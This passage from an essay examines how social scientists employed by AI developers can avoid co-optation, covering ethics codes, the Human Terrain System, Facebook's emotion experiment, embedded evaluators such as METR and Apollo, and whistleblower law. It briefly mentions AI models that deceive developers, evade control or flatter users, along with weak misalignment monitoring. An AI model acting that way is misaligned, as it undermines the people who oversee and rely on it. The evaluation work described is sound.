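Others argue that if conscientious people refuse these jobs, less conscientious people will take them. This is sometimes right, but the same argument can justify taking almost any job, so its strength depends on who would be hired instead and what the conscientious person would otherwise have done. Kinder told Tiku that few experts both understand AI deeply and have the public's trust. When one of them joins a company, the public may lose someone who could criticise the company freely, even if the company gains an honest employee.

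### Tests for an observer

In a reasonable compromise, the researcher can say what she gave up and what she got for it, and someone can check later whether she got it. Suchman's group played down workplace democracy when talking to Xerox and in return had years to design systems with the people who would use them. In co-optation, the researcher keeps making concessions while the company doesn't have to make any. An observer can rarely tell the two apart from one decision, but may be able to after a few years of work.

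One test is whether the researchers' questions have narrowed. Court documents from Meta show how this can happen. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes researchers who wanted to partner with the University of Chicago to follow young people's well-being over several years. When company lawyers resisted, the researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes, or a long-term study that wasn't specifically about Facebook or Instagram.

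Either change alone could look like a compromise, but a study with both would have had almost no chance of finding that Meta's products harmed anyone. These researchers knew what they were losing and complained about it. A fully co-opted team would no longer have proposed the original study. Outsiders seldom see such messages, but they can compare what a researcher asked before she joined with what she asks now. A difference may not mean co-optation, because people also specialise for ordinary reasons.

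**Has any finding hurt the company's interests?** It might have reduced revenue, delayed a launch or created a legal risk. Findings that help catch spammers don't count, because the company wanted to catch them anyway. A new team may not have made such a finding yet. If it still hasn't after five years, either the product does very little harm or the team is looking in the wrong places.

**Can the researcher name a decision she would oppose in public?** The decision should be specific enough that other people would recognise it if it happened. "Anything unethical" is too vague, because her sense of what is unethical may drift along with the company's. For Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI's testing of advertisements turned out to be such a decision. If a researcher's contract prevents her from answering, that isn't her fault, and observers shouldn't treat her silence as approval.

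**Do the topics left unstudied follow the company's interests?** Every small team leaves most topics unstudied, so a single gap is very weak evidence of co-optation. An observer could list the questions that users, unions and outside academics are asking, mark the ones the team has studied, and see whether the rest have anything in common. It would be suspicious if most of the unstudied questions threatened the company's main source of income.

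### One team, judged by topic

A hypothetical developer sells a chatbot to universities and employs six people to study its effects on students. A sociologist of education has led the team for three years. Before she joined, she wrote about whether universities should buy such products at all. Her team now studies the narrower question of which settings help students most. She reasonably explains that the company has data on the settings and that she can get them changed.

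In the second year, the team found that students who let the chatbot draft their essays did worse in exams they took without it. The company changed the product to ask for the student's own draft first. Use fell by 6 percent and two universities cancelled their contracts. The company published the study anyway.

When a reporter asks the sociologist what she would publicly oppose, she says she would object if the company sold students' conversations to employers. Two of her junior colleagues say their contracts don't let them answer.

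The gaps in the research are less reassuring. The team has never studied whether universities employ fewer teaching assistants after buying the chatbot, although the sales staff promise savings on them. It hasn't looked at whether poorer universities use the chatbot to replace teaching that richer ones keep. It also hasn't studied students with dyslexia, even though good results there would help sales, so some of the gaps probably exist because the team has only six people.

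Whether this team has been co-opted depends on the topic. The sociologist seems to have made a reasonable compromise on how the chatbot affects students' learning, and observers have good reason to take the team's findings there seriously. But she no longer asks the awkward question about teaching jobs, while the company still gets credit for employing a critic. She could find out how much freedom she has by proposing a study of teaching assistants. If the company refuses, she will have to decide whether to tell anyone.

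## What do professional ethics codes require of them?

A social scientist unsure which concessions she can make to an employer may consult her profession's code of ethics. The American Anthropological Association (AAA, 2012) approved its current code in November 2012, and sociologists have the American Sociological Association's *Code of Ethics* (2018). Both codes predate ChatGPT. Neither association seems to have revised its code since, and the AAA still listed the same seven principles on its website in December 2025. In 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asked its members to vote on a revised code for survey researchers, partly because of the growing use of AI (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*).

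### Five duties in two codes

| Duty | Anthropologists | Sociologists |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Think through possible harm before starting, and stop the project if necessary | Take all reasonable steps to protect participants and others the research might affect |
| Be open | Tell participants the purpose, methods and sponsor | Disclose funding, and describe the sponsor even in the rare cases when its name must stay secret |
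| Obtain consent | Get voluntary, informed consent, and renew it if the research changes | Get consent to study interactions or private behavior, unless an ethics board waives it |
| Weigh competing duties | Usually put the people studied first | Do the job faithfully, but refuse work that seems likely to break the code |
| Share results | Publish promptly and don't withhold results from participants, with some exceptions | Report findings fully, and share data unless an employer's agreement prevents it |

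The sociologists' code also requires a sociologist who hires staff to tell candidates about any limits on what they can research and publish. She must also make reasonable efforts to stop her employer from making deceptive statements about her research. If a company advertised her study as proof that its chatbot was good for lonely people, and the study had not found that, she would have to object.

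In its ethics code, the American Anthropological Association warns against "compartmented" research, in which the researcher neither controls nor knows a project's overall goals. Someone who doesn't know what a study is for can't explain it honestly to the people taking part. This could easily happen at an AI developer. A researcher might tell users that their interviews will help improve the product, unaware that another team plans to use the transcripts to set prices.

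Both codes leave a good deal to judgment. For example, anthropologists must not accept conditions that "inappropriately" change the purpose of their research. An anthropologist who drops a question at a lawyer's request has to decide for herself whether that was inappropriate.

### How anthropologists came to accept private research

In 1948 the council of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) urged sponsors to give researchers complete freedom to publish, as long as the researchers protected the people they had studied. A sponsor that disliked the results could keep its name off them but should let the researcher publish elsewhere. The resolution and the stricter rules that followed appear in the association's *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*.

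Military research prompted those rules. In 1965 the US Army was funding Project Camelot, a study of what causes internal conflicts in countries such as Chile and how governments affect them. The project, which cost more than $6 million, ended soon after the public learned of it, but the Vietnam War prolonged the debate over such research. Under the 1971 principles, anthropologists' "paramount responsibility" was to the people they studied, and they were not to do secret research or give sponsors any report that the public couldn't also read. A product user researcher at an AI developer would probably break that rule within her first month, because most of her findings never leave the company.

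From about 1986, most professional anthropologists in the United States worked outside universities, and many of them thought the 1971 rules of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) suited only professors. The 1990 code let anthropologists keep results private if they made this clear to everyone concerned at the start. In the 1998 code, the AAA dropped its separate rule on secret research and asked anthropologists to share their findings with other scholars "whenever possible". The commission that drafted the 1998 code had decided that the same duties should apply no matter who paid for the research, according to the AAA's *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics*.

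The argument resumed in 2007, after the Army began sending social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan. At the AAA's business meeting that November, members voted to restore the 1971 language on secrecy. Wiedman (2008), in *NAPA AAA Ethics Position 2008*, objected on behalf of practising anthropologists that the language was outdated. He warned that people who worked for companies and agencies would leave for other professional organisations.

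David Price, an anthropologist who has written about his discipline's links with the military, took the opposite view in an interview for Keller's *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists* (2008). He thought much of the resistance came from people in industry who worked with proprietary data. In his own applied work, he had managed to make every report accessible to the people he studied. He said a stricter code could help employees renegotiate their employers' rules.

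The board of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) settled on a compromise, partly because publishing everything could reveal the locations of archaeological sites and threatened species. Under the revised code (AAA, 2009), researchers could do proprietary research if they were open about its purpose and backers and expected to use the results appropriately. Clandestine research was a clear violation. The 2012 code, which 93 percent of voting members approved (Jaschik, 2012), is similar in spirit but relies more on general principles.

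Price's argument depends on how much employers want to hire anthropologists. An applicant to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team who insisted on the 1971 rule would probably have lost the job to an engineer not bound by it.

The compromise treats hiding a study from its participants as much worse than hiding the results from the public. That distinction makes more sense for a study of twelve office workers than for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, whose participants are a large part of the public. Under the 2012 code, anthropologists should not withhold results from participants, especially when they share those results with others. An internal report to executives about harm to users would seem to break this rule, unless the users had freely agreed to limited circulation or the researcher needed to protect someone's safety or privacy.

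### The Human Terrain System

The dispute was about the Army's Human Terrain System, which attached small teams of social scientists and military personnel to combat units to help commanders understand local people. Newsweek (2013) names the anthropologist Montgomery McFate as one of its key creators. After Colonel Martin Schweitzer credited a team with some of his brigade's success in Afghanistan, the Defense Department authorised a $40 million expansion in 2007. By late 2009 the programme had 27 teams and 417 employees, according to Circling the Lion's Den (2009), a blog that summarised the AAA's investigation. Only 49 of the employees had a doctorate.

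On 31 October 2007 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) announced its disapproval. It had five objections:

1. Anthropologists in a war zone couldn't always identify themselves as anthropologists and explain what they were doing.
2. Their duties to their military units might conflict with their duty not to harm the people they studied.
3. People surrounded by soldiers might not feel free to refuse an interview.
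4. Commanders could use the information to choose targets.
5. The programme might put other anthropologists, and the people they studied, in danger.

Goodman, Price and colleagues (2007), in the association's *AAA Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology*, saw both opportunities and risks in military work, and declined to recommend that anthropologists avoid it. But after examining the Human Terrain System, the same commission concluded in December 2009 that such work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". Military missions determined the research, which had no outside review. The researchers collected data during a war, as part of a counterinsurgency campaign, from people who might feel coerced.

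Inside Higher Ed quoted a budget document that supported the commission's concern about how the Army would use the data. In it, the Defense Department said it planned to use the information "as an element of combat power".

Supporters replied that the programme was anthropologising the military rather than militarising anthropology. Steve Fondacaro, who managed it, argued that soldiers with some cultural training could not replace social scientists, just as medics could not replace physicians (ASIS International, *Anthropology and the Army*, 2010). Schweitzer told the New York Times that his unit's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since its team arrived. If the team caused even part of that fall, it may have saved many lives, including those of Afghans. But he had no similar brigade without a team for comparison, and fighting rises and falls for many reasons. A later defence in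 Small Wars Journal objected that critics still judged the programme by its early failures.

The defenders mostly argued about results, while the commission argued about the conditions of the research. A team could have prevented a raid on a village whose people still had no safe way to refuse its questions. I think most outsiders would agree that the commission had the stronger argument, because without external review nobody could check the benefits or the harms.

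The teams worked in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2014, according to Sims's *The Human Terrain System*, a study for the US Army War College. Attacks in 2008 killed three of the programme's social scientists. CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015), a critic's account, puts the total cost at $726 million and describes former employees protesting after the programme quietly ended. The AAA's 2007 statement of disapproval was probably not decisive, since the programme grew quickly afterwards and lasted for years.

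### Which objections apply to a company

The objections to interviewing people with an armed escort and to picking targets for a raid depend on war. Nobody at an AI developer does either to users, so the objections don't apply there, though they could if a developer's social scientists studied people on behalf of an army.

The objection about control applies more widely, because a company owns the data and can use them for new purposes after the researcher has finished. A study of lonely users might help engineers design break reminders, or help the advertising staff find people who will keep talking. Similarly, managers at Xerox responded to Orr's radios for technicians by considering whether they could employ fewer technicians.

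Research inside AI developers can also lack external review. American federal rules require ethics review mainly for federally funded research, so a company that pays for its own studies can often decide whether to seek outside review. Consent is also unclear because most chatbot users don't know they are being studied, whereas Afghan villagers may have been afraid to refuse.

### Analysing users' conversations

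When Anthropic's researchers use tools like Clio to study users' conversations, the company relies on the terms and privacy policy that users accept when they sign up.

The American Sociological Association's code requires sociologists to get consent to study private behavior if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing it. Many users seem to have expected privacy, although a lawyer could argue that accepting the terms made that expectation unreasonable. Few people read the terms, and Hitzig remarked that users confided in ChatGPT partly because they saw no hidden purpose. Anthropologists must also tell participants about a study's goals, methods and expected outcomes. A general sentence about improving the service gives users almost none of this information.

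The sociologists' code contains two possible ways around the problem. One applies to internet sites that aren't public, where a sociologist may get permission from the site's managers instead of the participants. Read literally, this would let an AI developer give its own sociologists permission. The rule makes more sense for an outsider who wants to study a private forum, where the manager might protect the members. A sociologist shouldn't rely on it when the manager is her employer.

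The other way is to ask an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, to waive consent. The risk must be minimal, and the study must be impracticable if everyone has to agree. A waiver can be justified when asking for consent would skew the sample. Suppose 1 percent of users depend heavily on a chatbot, and only 10 percent of them agree to take part, compared with 40 percent of other users. Dependent users would then make up about 0.25 percent of the sample, and the study would understate how common heavy dependence is by a factor of four.

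A company's privacy staff can reduce the risk of a leak, but they are not an independent ethics board. They might check carefully that no analyst can read a user's messages but never ask whether the study should take place.

Another conflict arises after the analysis, because sociologists must not try to identify people in large sets of internet data, yet Anthropic's safety staff can trace Clio's results to individual accounts. Banning a spammer is hardly unethical, but a sociologist who defined a category for research might later find colleagues using it to single out individuals. She could ask the company to keep research and enforcement separate, or at least to tell users plainly about both.

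### Experimenting on users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without asking them. Adam Kramer, a psychologist at the company, worked on the study with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, two communication researchers who were at Cornell University at the time. Facebook left out some friends' posts that contained positive words for one group of users, and some that contained negative words for another. For comparison groups, it left out posts at random.

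Users who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. Kramer and his colleagues called this emotional contagion. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand, and a person's choice of words only roughly indicates how they feel.

The dispute began when the study appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2014. The researchers wrote that users had accepted Facebook's data policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Forbes then reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell had decided that its review board didn't need to examine the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had seen only the results. PNAS published an expression of concern that the study might not have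 fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. Kramer wrote that the paper's benefits may not have justified all the anxiety it caused.

Sociologists' rules would have allowed some concealment in Facebook's experiment, since telling people that their feeds were about to become gloomier would have spoiled it. But the rules required that the risk be minimal, that no equally good alternative exist, and that an ethics board approve. In most cases, researchers also had to explain the study to participants afterwards. Facebook's experiment may have met the requirements on risk and alternatives, but it didn't have an ethics board's approval, and participants weren't given an explanation afterwards.

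The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment. Facebook was already deciding which posts people saw, and it could have made the same change for everyone without studying the effects. A trial at least shows whether a change hurts people. She and her colleagues later found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy on its own.

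Requiring individual consent for every A/B test could be counterproductive, since a company might stop measuring harm while continuing to change its product. But Facebook's researchers wanted to test whether they could change people's emotions, including for the worse. When researchers suspect that one version will make people feel worse, those people should be able to choose whether to take part, or at least have an independent board protecting their interests.

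OpenAI has run both kinds of test. People agreed to take part in its trial with MIT, but those who tried the flattering update of April 2025 were ordinary customers. The public record shows no review of the update test by anyone outside the company. The update test may well have carried more risk than the trial, but it counted as product development.

In October 2014, Facebook announced a new review process for sensitive research, with a panel of its own senior staff. This was an improvement, but members of such a panel might find it hard to refuse a study that their managers want. Sociologists' rules also call for a body with expertise in the ethics of social science.

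### Observing colleagues

An ethnographer who wants to learn how a company decides to release a model has to study her own colleagues. The engineers Anthropic surveyed and interviewed about their use of AI knew they were taking part in a study. But an ethnographer also learns from lunches, meetings and Slack, where colleagues may forget that she is doing research.

Under the sociologists' code, she should remind them periodically, get their consent before recording, and protect subordinates who decline. She needs an ethics board's approval before turning something she noticed in her ordinary work into research. The American Anthropological Association's *Maintain Respectful and Ethical Professional Relationships* adds a duty to support a fair workplace.

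A company can give an embedded social scientist access to documents, and a vice-president can let her attend meetings. But the vice-president can't consent to the research on behalf of the engineers in the room, who may worry that refusing will make them look uncooperative.

Suppose an engineer tells an embedded sociologist in confidence that he skipped half of an evaluation to meet a deadline. If she reports this and only three people run that evaluation, his manager could easily work out who told her. If she leaves it out, the company may release a model it hasn't properly tested. The sociologists' code allows exceptions to confidentiality in rare cases, when a researcher unexpectedly learns of a clear threat to someone's health or life. That exception might cover a skipped test of how the model answers suicidal users, but it wouldn't cover a skipped mathematics test.

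She can make this less painful by explaining at the start what she would not keep secret. AI developers have recently received subpoenas, so she should also warn colleagues that a court or regulator might obtain her notes. If she is an anthropologist, the engineers should normally be able to read her conclusions about them, and a company that wants only its executives to see the report is asking her to treat colleagues as informants.

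### How the associations enforce their codes

The American Anthropological Association does not punish anyone for breaking its code. It used to have a complaints procedure, but by 1995 no case had reached a final hearing and the association had never imposed a sanction. The association's commission concluded that it could not afford fair investigations, and that by examining only a few complaints it might seem to approve of the conduct described in the rest. The association now has an ethics advisory group that answers members' questions.

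The American Anthropological Association (AAA) did investigate one case after giving up adjudication. In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney accused the geneticist James Neel and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon of serious misconduct among the Yanomami people of South America. An AAA task force said it was not conducting an investigation, but it criticised both men. In 2003 members voted to reject the most serious charge, that the two had started or worsened a measles epidemic. The episode supports the commission's view that the association wasn't equipped to act as a court.

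The American Sociological Association has a working procedure for enforcing its ethics code. Under its *Policies and Procedures* (2020), a committee can investigate complaints, issue a private or public reprimand, withdraw privileges or end someone's membership. But only a member or the committee itself can bring a complaint, normally within 18 months of the conduct or its discovery. A ChatGPT user who discovered that a sociologist had studied her messages couldn't file one unless she belonged to the association. The committee had no major cases when it began reviewing the code in 1994, according to the association's *A History of the ASA Code of Ethics* (2016). Sociologists may have been behaving well, or few people may have thought complaining was worthwhile.

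Losing membership wouldn't stop a sociologist from working for an AI developer. The codes don't apply to most of her colleagues. The researchers behind the Facebook study came from psychology and communication, and many of the people who study users at Anthropic trained in computing or engineering. The ACM, the professional association for computing, has its own code but accepts complaints only about its members.

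A company could give a study to an engineer after a sociologist had refused it on ethical grounds. The code gives her no power to stop her colleagues from running it, but her refusal might still do some good if she explained it in writing, because colleagues from other fields may not have thought about consent.

### Professions with licences

Doctors have more to lose than social scientists if they breach professional ethics, because they can be barred from practising. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council struck off Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research had linked a vaccine to autism, so he could no longer practise medicine in Britain. It found, among other things, that he had subjected children to invasive tests without proper ethical approval. The decision came twelve years after he published the research, so even a powerful regulator can be slow.

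Licensing boards can also fail to act. James Mitchell, a psychologist, helped design the CIA's harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects. Another psychologist later filed a complaint against him with Mitchell's licensing board in Texas. The American Psychological Association told the board that it would expel any member who had done what the complaint described, but Mitchell was no longer a member. The board dismissed the complaint in 2011 for lack of evidence.

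Some of the clinicians who advised OpenAI on emotional reliance presumably hold licences. But a medical board may not treat writing a model's example answers as practising medicine, so a licence might protect users less than the clinicians' titles suggest.

Licensing social scientists would be harder still. The law could hardly reserve interviewing for anthropologists the way it reserves surgery for surgeons, because journalists and product managers interview people every day. A company could also avoid the requirement by changing a job title. Requiring independent review of all risky studies of users would be more effective, because it would also cover studies run by engineers.

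## Which terms of employment and access protect their work?

An ethics code binds the social scientist but not her employer, so her protection depends mostly on her contract and on employment law. She may also be able to choose whether to become an employee. The table compares the usual terms of five arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the person can see | Who can stop publication | Effect on a launch |
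|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The company | User data, unreleased models and internal discussions, if her job requires them | The company | Through colleagues, seldom by right |
| Academic on leave | Usually the company | Much the same as an employee | Usually the company | Much the same, though she can more easily afford to quit |
| Joint study with a university | The company, the university or a grant | Data agreed for one study | It depends on the contract, but the company can withhold data | Small, unless a product team wants the answer |
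| Outside researcher given data | A university or a grant | A dataset that the company prepared | Often nobody, once she has the data | Almost none |
| Outside assessor working inside | Often donors, with the company supplying computing | Selected models, tests, documents and staff | The company can remove confidential details | Advice only |

A social scientist employed by the developer can see the most but has the least control over what she publishes. The more control the company keeps over publication, the less a finding in its favor will persuade outsiders.

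Joint studies, such as OpenAI's with MIT, are meant to provide both access and credibility. Meta's study of the 2020 US election gave outside academics an unusual degree of independence. They took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He thought the research was rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics didn't know what data Meta had, so they depended on its staff to tell them what they could ask for. This made it harder for them to choose good research questions, which made their right to publish less useful.

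### What outsiders can learn from totals

Anthropic has given outside researchers aggregate data about how people use Claude, through a pilot and the public releases of its Economic Index. These are totals for groups of conversations. The Index, for example, shows what share of Claude's use relates to each kind of work task, and how often people hand over a whole task instead of working on it with Claude. Researchers don't get the conversations themselves or anything that would let them track an individual user.

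This can be enough for important work. In 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined the Index with payroll records from another company. They found that employment had fallen for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where people used AI to automate tasks. Anthropic couldn't have learned this from its own data.

Totals are much less useful for studying dependence. Suppose a company reports 10,000 conversations about loneliness in a month. They could come from 10,000 people who each raised the subject once, or from 500 people who each came back 20 times. The second case is far more worrying, but the total is the same. The company could fix this without revealing anyone's messages by also reporting the number of accounts and how many of them returned the next month. But an outsider has to know enough about the data to ask for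 those figures.

### The assessors inside Anthropic

The newest arrangement is to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions of certain confidential details. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

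Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that material and tell the public what they conclude. The evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Anthropic likened the METR team to examiners who work inside banks. Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, had already criticised that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). A bank examiner has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties might have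 to withdraw from an audit.

The objection about authority is right, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything. METR's ties to Anthropic are also a reason for caution, though its reports on the company haven't seemed biased in the company's favour.

### What METR saw and readers could not

METR published its first report after the announcement on 20 October. It concerned Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report, not through the new employee-like access. The older terms they worked under let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic made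 no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that these examples existed and that they suggested weaker monitoring, but not what they were.

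METR's deeper investigation, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They also used staffing data and employee surveys, but their access still had limits, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

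They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In a companion review, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it had been able to discuss.

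By METR's own account, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR completely can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had warned of this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to certify that a company is safe, and that it won't mature if the public has to rely on judgments it can't inspect.

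### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, which studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

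Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff have six weeks, from early December, to examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. They can use at least one unreleased OpenAI model and read its raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and pays for the computing, but doesn't pay them. OpenAI also decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

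Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which sits above the managers, will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, but the terms don't oblige anyone to act on them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

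Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its agreement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has two terms that would matter a great deal to a social scientist. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. And Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

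Goodfire's role is different again, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics complained that OpenAI had promised more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other staff. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

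Within three weeks, Apollo was in dispute with its host, OpenAI. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. Without the full agreement, outsiders can't tell who is right. But Apollo has so far been able to complain in public and keep its place, which few employees could count on. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

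### Could the same design work for social research?

All these assessors study risks from models, mostly the risk that a model deceives its developer or escapes its control. None has the job of finding out whether ChatGPT makes people lonely. Their methods are closer to those of social scientists than their subjects are, since METR interviewed staff and used surveys to study how Anthropic works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself, and ethnographers study workplace norms.

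A social assessor would start from a claim the company makes, perhaps that its break reminders help heavy users. She would need the results of A/B tests, a way to contact users who agree to take part, and an independent ethics board. She would also need far more than six weeks. OpenAI's month-long trial with MIT couldn't establish whether heavy use caused loneliness.

Some current restrictions would hurt her less than they hurt Apollo or Transluce. She could work mainly on released models, because the public uses those. A finding about users' friendships would also seldom help a competitor train a better model, so the company would have a weaker case for redacting it.

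The rules on talking to staff would hurt her much more. An engineer may tell an ethnographer over lunch that everyone stops raising objections once the launch date is set. She would have difficulty establishing this independently, and the company would be unlikely to confirm it. Under Apollo's terms, she might have to leave out the most important thing she learned. A list of approved contacts would make things worse, because it would probably name people the company trusts to speak for it. She would need the right to publish employees' anonymous accounts, with the company free to add its reply.

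### When the law protects a whistleblower

If her contract doesn't protect her work, a researcher may consider reporting her finding to the authorities. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developers it covers can't punish these employees for reporting or use contracts to stop them from reporting. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

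SB 53's protection covers breaches of the law itself and specific, substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

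Most social harms don't happen in a single incident. If a chatbot made a million people slightly lonelier over two years, the total harm could be very large without coming close to meeting the definition. A social scientist who studies lonely users also might not count as a protected employee, because her job isn't to assess catastrophic incidents. The METR staff at Anthropic wouldn't count either, because METR employs them.

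An older California law is more useful to her because it protects employees who tell the government or a superior about anything they reasonably believe violates a law. If her company advertised a chatbot as good for lonely people while its own studies showed the opposite, she could report it as consumer deception. However, much of what social scientists find is harmful but legal.

European law covers more people and more subjects. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it applies to breaches of EU rules on consumer protection, product safety and privacy. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and it requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company that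 ignored evidence of such effects might be breaching the Act. But the directive only protects people who report a breach, and it protects those who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The main proposal in the US Congress has been the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. "Public health" might cover a chatbot that worsened psychosis, but it would be much harder to apply to flattery or lost teaching jobs.

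Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement forbade anyone who signed it to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

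Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. That July Anthropic said it was removing the non-disparagement terms that some of its own agreements contained and wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Dropping non-disparagement clauses helped later critics such as Zoë Hitzig, but it didn't free anyone to publish internal data. Without a non-disparagement clause, a former employee can say that the company was careless, but a confidentiality clause still stops her from showing the study that proves it.

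### Terms to settle before taking the post

The law doesn't cover most of what a social scientist is likely to find, so she should negotiate protections before she signs, while the company is still trying to hire her. The evidence for the following terms is uneven.

A time limit on publication review is the easiest protection to ask for. The contract could give the company 30 days to name specific confidential details, after which the researcher may publish. Such a limit is practical. In 1999 the US National Institutes of Health advised universities that companies could reasonably delay publication for 30 to 60 days while they protected their patents, and Google told Timnit Gebru's team that its reviewers needed two weeks. Nobody seems to have compared AI researchers who have a deadline with those who don't, so its effect on what they publish is unknown.

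She should pair it with a right to say that the company removed something and how much the removal mattered. This term has the best evidence behind it because METR has used it. Without that right, readers of the November assessment might have assumed they were seeing most of the evidence. The term also places little burden on a company unless the company plans to redact a great deal.

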